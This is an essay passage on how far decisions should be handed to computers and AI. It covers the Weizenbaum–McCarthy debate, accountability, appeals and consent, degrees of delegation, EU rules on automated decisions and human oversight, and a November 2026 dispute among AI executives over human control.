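Weizenbaum and McCarthy agreed on more than their tone suggests. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He also accepted McCarthy's remark that a computer should not do a task that nobody should do. They disagreed about whether computers should do tasks that are proper for people.

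McCarthy argued that step 2 does not follow from step 1. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind have very unusual experience, yet develop a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. The comparison is weaker than he thought, because deaf-blind people still have human bodies, families and fears. Language models are a better counterexample because they have none of these. They were trained on a vast amount of human writing, so the considerations they list about a divorce or a prison sentence are mostly ones that people raised first. But those considerations may not be what produces the models' answers, as the research on chess explanations showed.

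Weizenbaum's defence of step 3 concerned psychotherapy. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he compared such a "cure" to a lobotomy, which may relieve a disorder while doing terrible harm. McCarthy answered that an operation does not cure someone if it destroys essential parts of their personality. He thought work on a computer therapist was premature, but asked whether it would be immoral to attempt one with medicine's usual precautions for testing benefits and side effects.

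McCarthy's proposal deals with much of the worry, because a trial could measure whether patients came to think less of themselves. But Weizenbaum also thought that machine therapy would damage a whole culture's idea of being human, and comparing two groups of patients would miss an effect on everyone. He gave little evidence that this would happen, and his own example of surgeons who come to see people as things to cut and sew shows that human practitioners can do the same kind of harm.

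*What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on Weizenbaum's argument, uses Deep Blue as an example of a program that people can understand in general without knowing why it made a particular move. Deep Blue is a poor example, because its builders could reconstruct why it moved its bishop in the second game. In any case, not knowing a machine's reasons bears on whether to trust it, and Step 3 has to hold even for a machine that deserves trust. The machine's strangeness is therefore not a good enough reason to accept Step 3.

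### Answering, objecting and consenting

One common reason for keeping a person in charge is that someone must answer for the outcome. Driving is a good test of this reason because those who favour handing over decisions often cite it. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars would halve that number, insisting on human drivers so that there was somebody to blame would lead to about 20,000 avoidable deaths a year.

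Accountability is not a good enough reason to keep a decision with people, because it does not require a human decision-maker. It requires a person or company that can change or withdraw the system and that suffers if it fails. An airline has to answer for a crash whether the pilot or the autopilot was flying, and a carmaker could answer for its software in the same way. Adding a human decision-maker can even make things worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control a "moral crumple zone".

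A second reason is that the people affected by a decision need a way to object. Imagine a benefits office that handles 10,000 valid claims. Its officials wrongly refuse 800 of them, while a program would refuse only 400. Half of the claimants who are turned down appeal, and human reviewers correct 80 percent of the mistakes that reach them.

| Who decides first | Wrongly refused | Put right on appeal | Still wrongly refused |
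|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, with appeals | 800 | 320 | 480 |
| Program, without appeals | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Program, with appeals | 400 | 160 | 240 |

Even without appeals, the program wrongs fewer people than the officials do. But the 400 people it wrongs can do nothing about it, and telling someone whose file contains another person's income that the program is usually right does not answer their complaint. Adding appeals reduces the number of people wronged and gives them a way to object. Keeping the officials instead would leave another 240 people without money they were owed, so the need to object is a reason to have a human hear appeals, but not to have a human make every decision.

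An appeal to a human reviewer has an advantage over an ordinary override because the claimant can supply a fact that the program lacked. The reviewer might still reject good advice, as people often did in the experiments on people and AI, and a second program might weigh the new fact more accurately. Some claimants would still want a person, because they think a decision that could leave them homeless should come from someone who knows what that would be like. That view is the most defensible form of Weizenbaum's step 3, but claimants who would rather have the more accurate hearing have an equally good case. Letting claimants choose would respect both preferences.

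Consent matters most when a decision binds people who cannot opt out of it. Suppose a program draws up a national health budget that would save 1,000 more lives a year than parliament's plan, and nobody disputes the figure. It would save them by closing hospitals in one region and opening hospitals in another. The people who lose their hospital must still pay their taxes. The program's accuracy gives them a reason to vote for its plan, but it does not give anyone the right to impose the plan without a vote.

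If parliament adopts the budget, requiring its consent does no harm. If parliament rejects it, 1,000 people a year die who could have lived, and anyone who defends parliament's right to refuse has to accept those deaths. The usual defence, that a government nobody can remove may stop serving the people it governs, is a prediction, and a sufficiently reliable machine might prove it false. Someone who would still object to such a machine must think that people are entitled to govern themselves even when they do it worse.

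A requirement of consent would still allow some transfers of power to a machine. Many parliaments let an unelected central bank set interest rates, and they could let a program do so on the same terms, as long as they could take the power back. A permanent transfer is different because it would also bind people born after the vote.

### Four degrees of delegation

"Letting the machine decide" covers arrangements that leave people with very different amounts of control. Insulin treatment for diabetes can illustrate four of them.

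| Arrangement | What the program does | What happens if nobody pays attention |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Suggests a dose, which the patient then injects | The patient gets no insulin |
| Acting with a human veto | Gives the dose unless the patient cancels it within five minutes | The patient gets the program's dose |
| Acting within set limits | Adjusts the dose continuously, up to a maximum that the doctor fixed | The patient gets the program's dose, but never more than the maximum |
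| Setting the goals | Determines what blood sugar to aim for, and how much risk and discomfort to accept in return | The patient lives by the program's priorities |

A machine that advises and a machine subject to veto can make identical recommendations, but if nobody responds, only the second machine acts. This difference matters more as the number of decisions grows. If a bank's program blocks 10,000 payments a day and an employee needs a minute to check each one, that employee can review 480 in eight hours, or less than 5 percent. The bank would need 21 such employees to check them all. With fewer, it would be more honest to describe the program as acting within limits and to put the effort into choosing those limits well.

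Limits also protect people differently from a veto. A maximum dose works even while the patient is asleep, but it guards only against the danger the doctor foresaw, and does nothing if the program gives too little. A veto can deal with dangers nobody foresaw, if someone notices them in time.

In Weizenbaum's terms, people hand over deciding in the first three arrangements and hand over choosing only in the last. As long as people set the goals, they can use them to judge whether the machine has failed. If the machine sets its own goals, people can still dislike the results, but the machine may be meeting those goals exactly. Wiener's warning about badly chosen objectives is therefore a reason for people to choose them more carefully and to keep the power to change them.

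People can also leave a choice of goals to a machine without meaning to. A court might ask a program only to sort defendants into "release" and "detain". The program needs a threshold to separate the two groups, and that threshold determines how many harmless people the court will jail to prevent one serious crime. If the judges never discuss the threshold, the program's developers have chosen it for them.

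### Where European law draws the line

European law builds on these distinctions without using the same names. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit is a typical example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

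The right is the same whether the program makes half or twice as many mistakes as a bank clerk. In practice, the exceptions allow a great deal of automation, mostly in the form that did best in the benefits example, where a program decides first and a person hears objections.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, since a company could employ someone to approve whatever the program recommends. European data protection authorities say that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further, ruling in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an explanation of how a program used their data, and that a complex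 formula does not count as one.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes as high-risk many AI systems used in fields such as hiring, credit, policing and the courts. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust them too readily, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. When a system identifies someone by their face or other bodily features, two qualified people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them.

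The Act's preamble is firmer about judges. AI may support them, but "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This is close to Weizenbaum's view of judicial decisions, although the preamble guides interpretation and is not binding.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the fields the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it does not cover Wiener's war machine. On that subject there is only a political statement from November 2024, in which the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

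A court or hospital could satisfy Article 14 and still lose most of the benefit of a very accurate system if staff overrule the system too often. The rule makes more sense as a safeguard for the rare case when something has plainly gone wrong.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had helped to start the discussion with an October lecture at Harvard, later published as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He said that the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable."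 He urged his audience to reject this consensus, since believing that something will happen is no reason to think that it should.

On 25 November Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. She linked this view to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a February interview he had said that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, in effect rejecting the premise that whoever decides best should always decide.

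Executives at rival companies had already spoken in favor of human control, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will". He argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to Castro's Newsweek report, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which greater efficiency does not justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks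 on the topic, though Castro reports that he pointed to his essays and interviews calling for democratic oversight.

The quarrel was partly about wording. "Free will" came from the Axios headline, while the article described handing over some decisions, which Amodei does favour. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he distinguished between governing society and completing a task. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. In many such cases, he wrote, more freedom for AI was "clearly desirable" and would save lives. He also accepted that some uses might have to slow down or stop, including using AI with too little supervision to build the next generation of AI.

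Altman had used the same words, "terrible idea", about a gradual handover of society's future. Both men rejected this extreme while their companies sold products that automate more and more work. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans. All of them had commercial reasons to look responsible, because Anthropic had gone public the week before and the others worked for its competitors.

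Five days later OpenAI published a more definite position. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would restrict what companies build, but the same statement calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Amodei's distinction works well for clear cases, such as driving, which is a task, and making traffic law, which is government. Bail is both, because estimating a defendant's risk is a task and jailing the defendant is an exercise of public power. His phrase "life-critical" is similarly ambiguous, since it covers both steering a car away from a pedestrian, where nearly everyone agrees on the goal, and giving the last intensive-care bed to one of two patients, where people disagree about whose claim is stronger. In a 2024 essay,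 he also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. An AI that did this would be setting goals for a whole society, even if each payment looked like a task.

Governing can also pass to machines one task at a time. A finance ministry might use AI to forecast revenue, then to draft the budget, and then to check the draft. Ministers would still sign the budget, and voters could still remove them. But if nobody in the ministry could prepare a budget without the AI, or tell whether its draft served the government's aims, the ministers would have no practical way to reject the draft. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which people no longer understand finance or politics at all. To remain able to reject the AI's draft, the ministry would have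 to pay some staff to go on preparing budgets themselves, even though the AI did it better.
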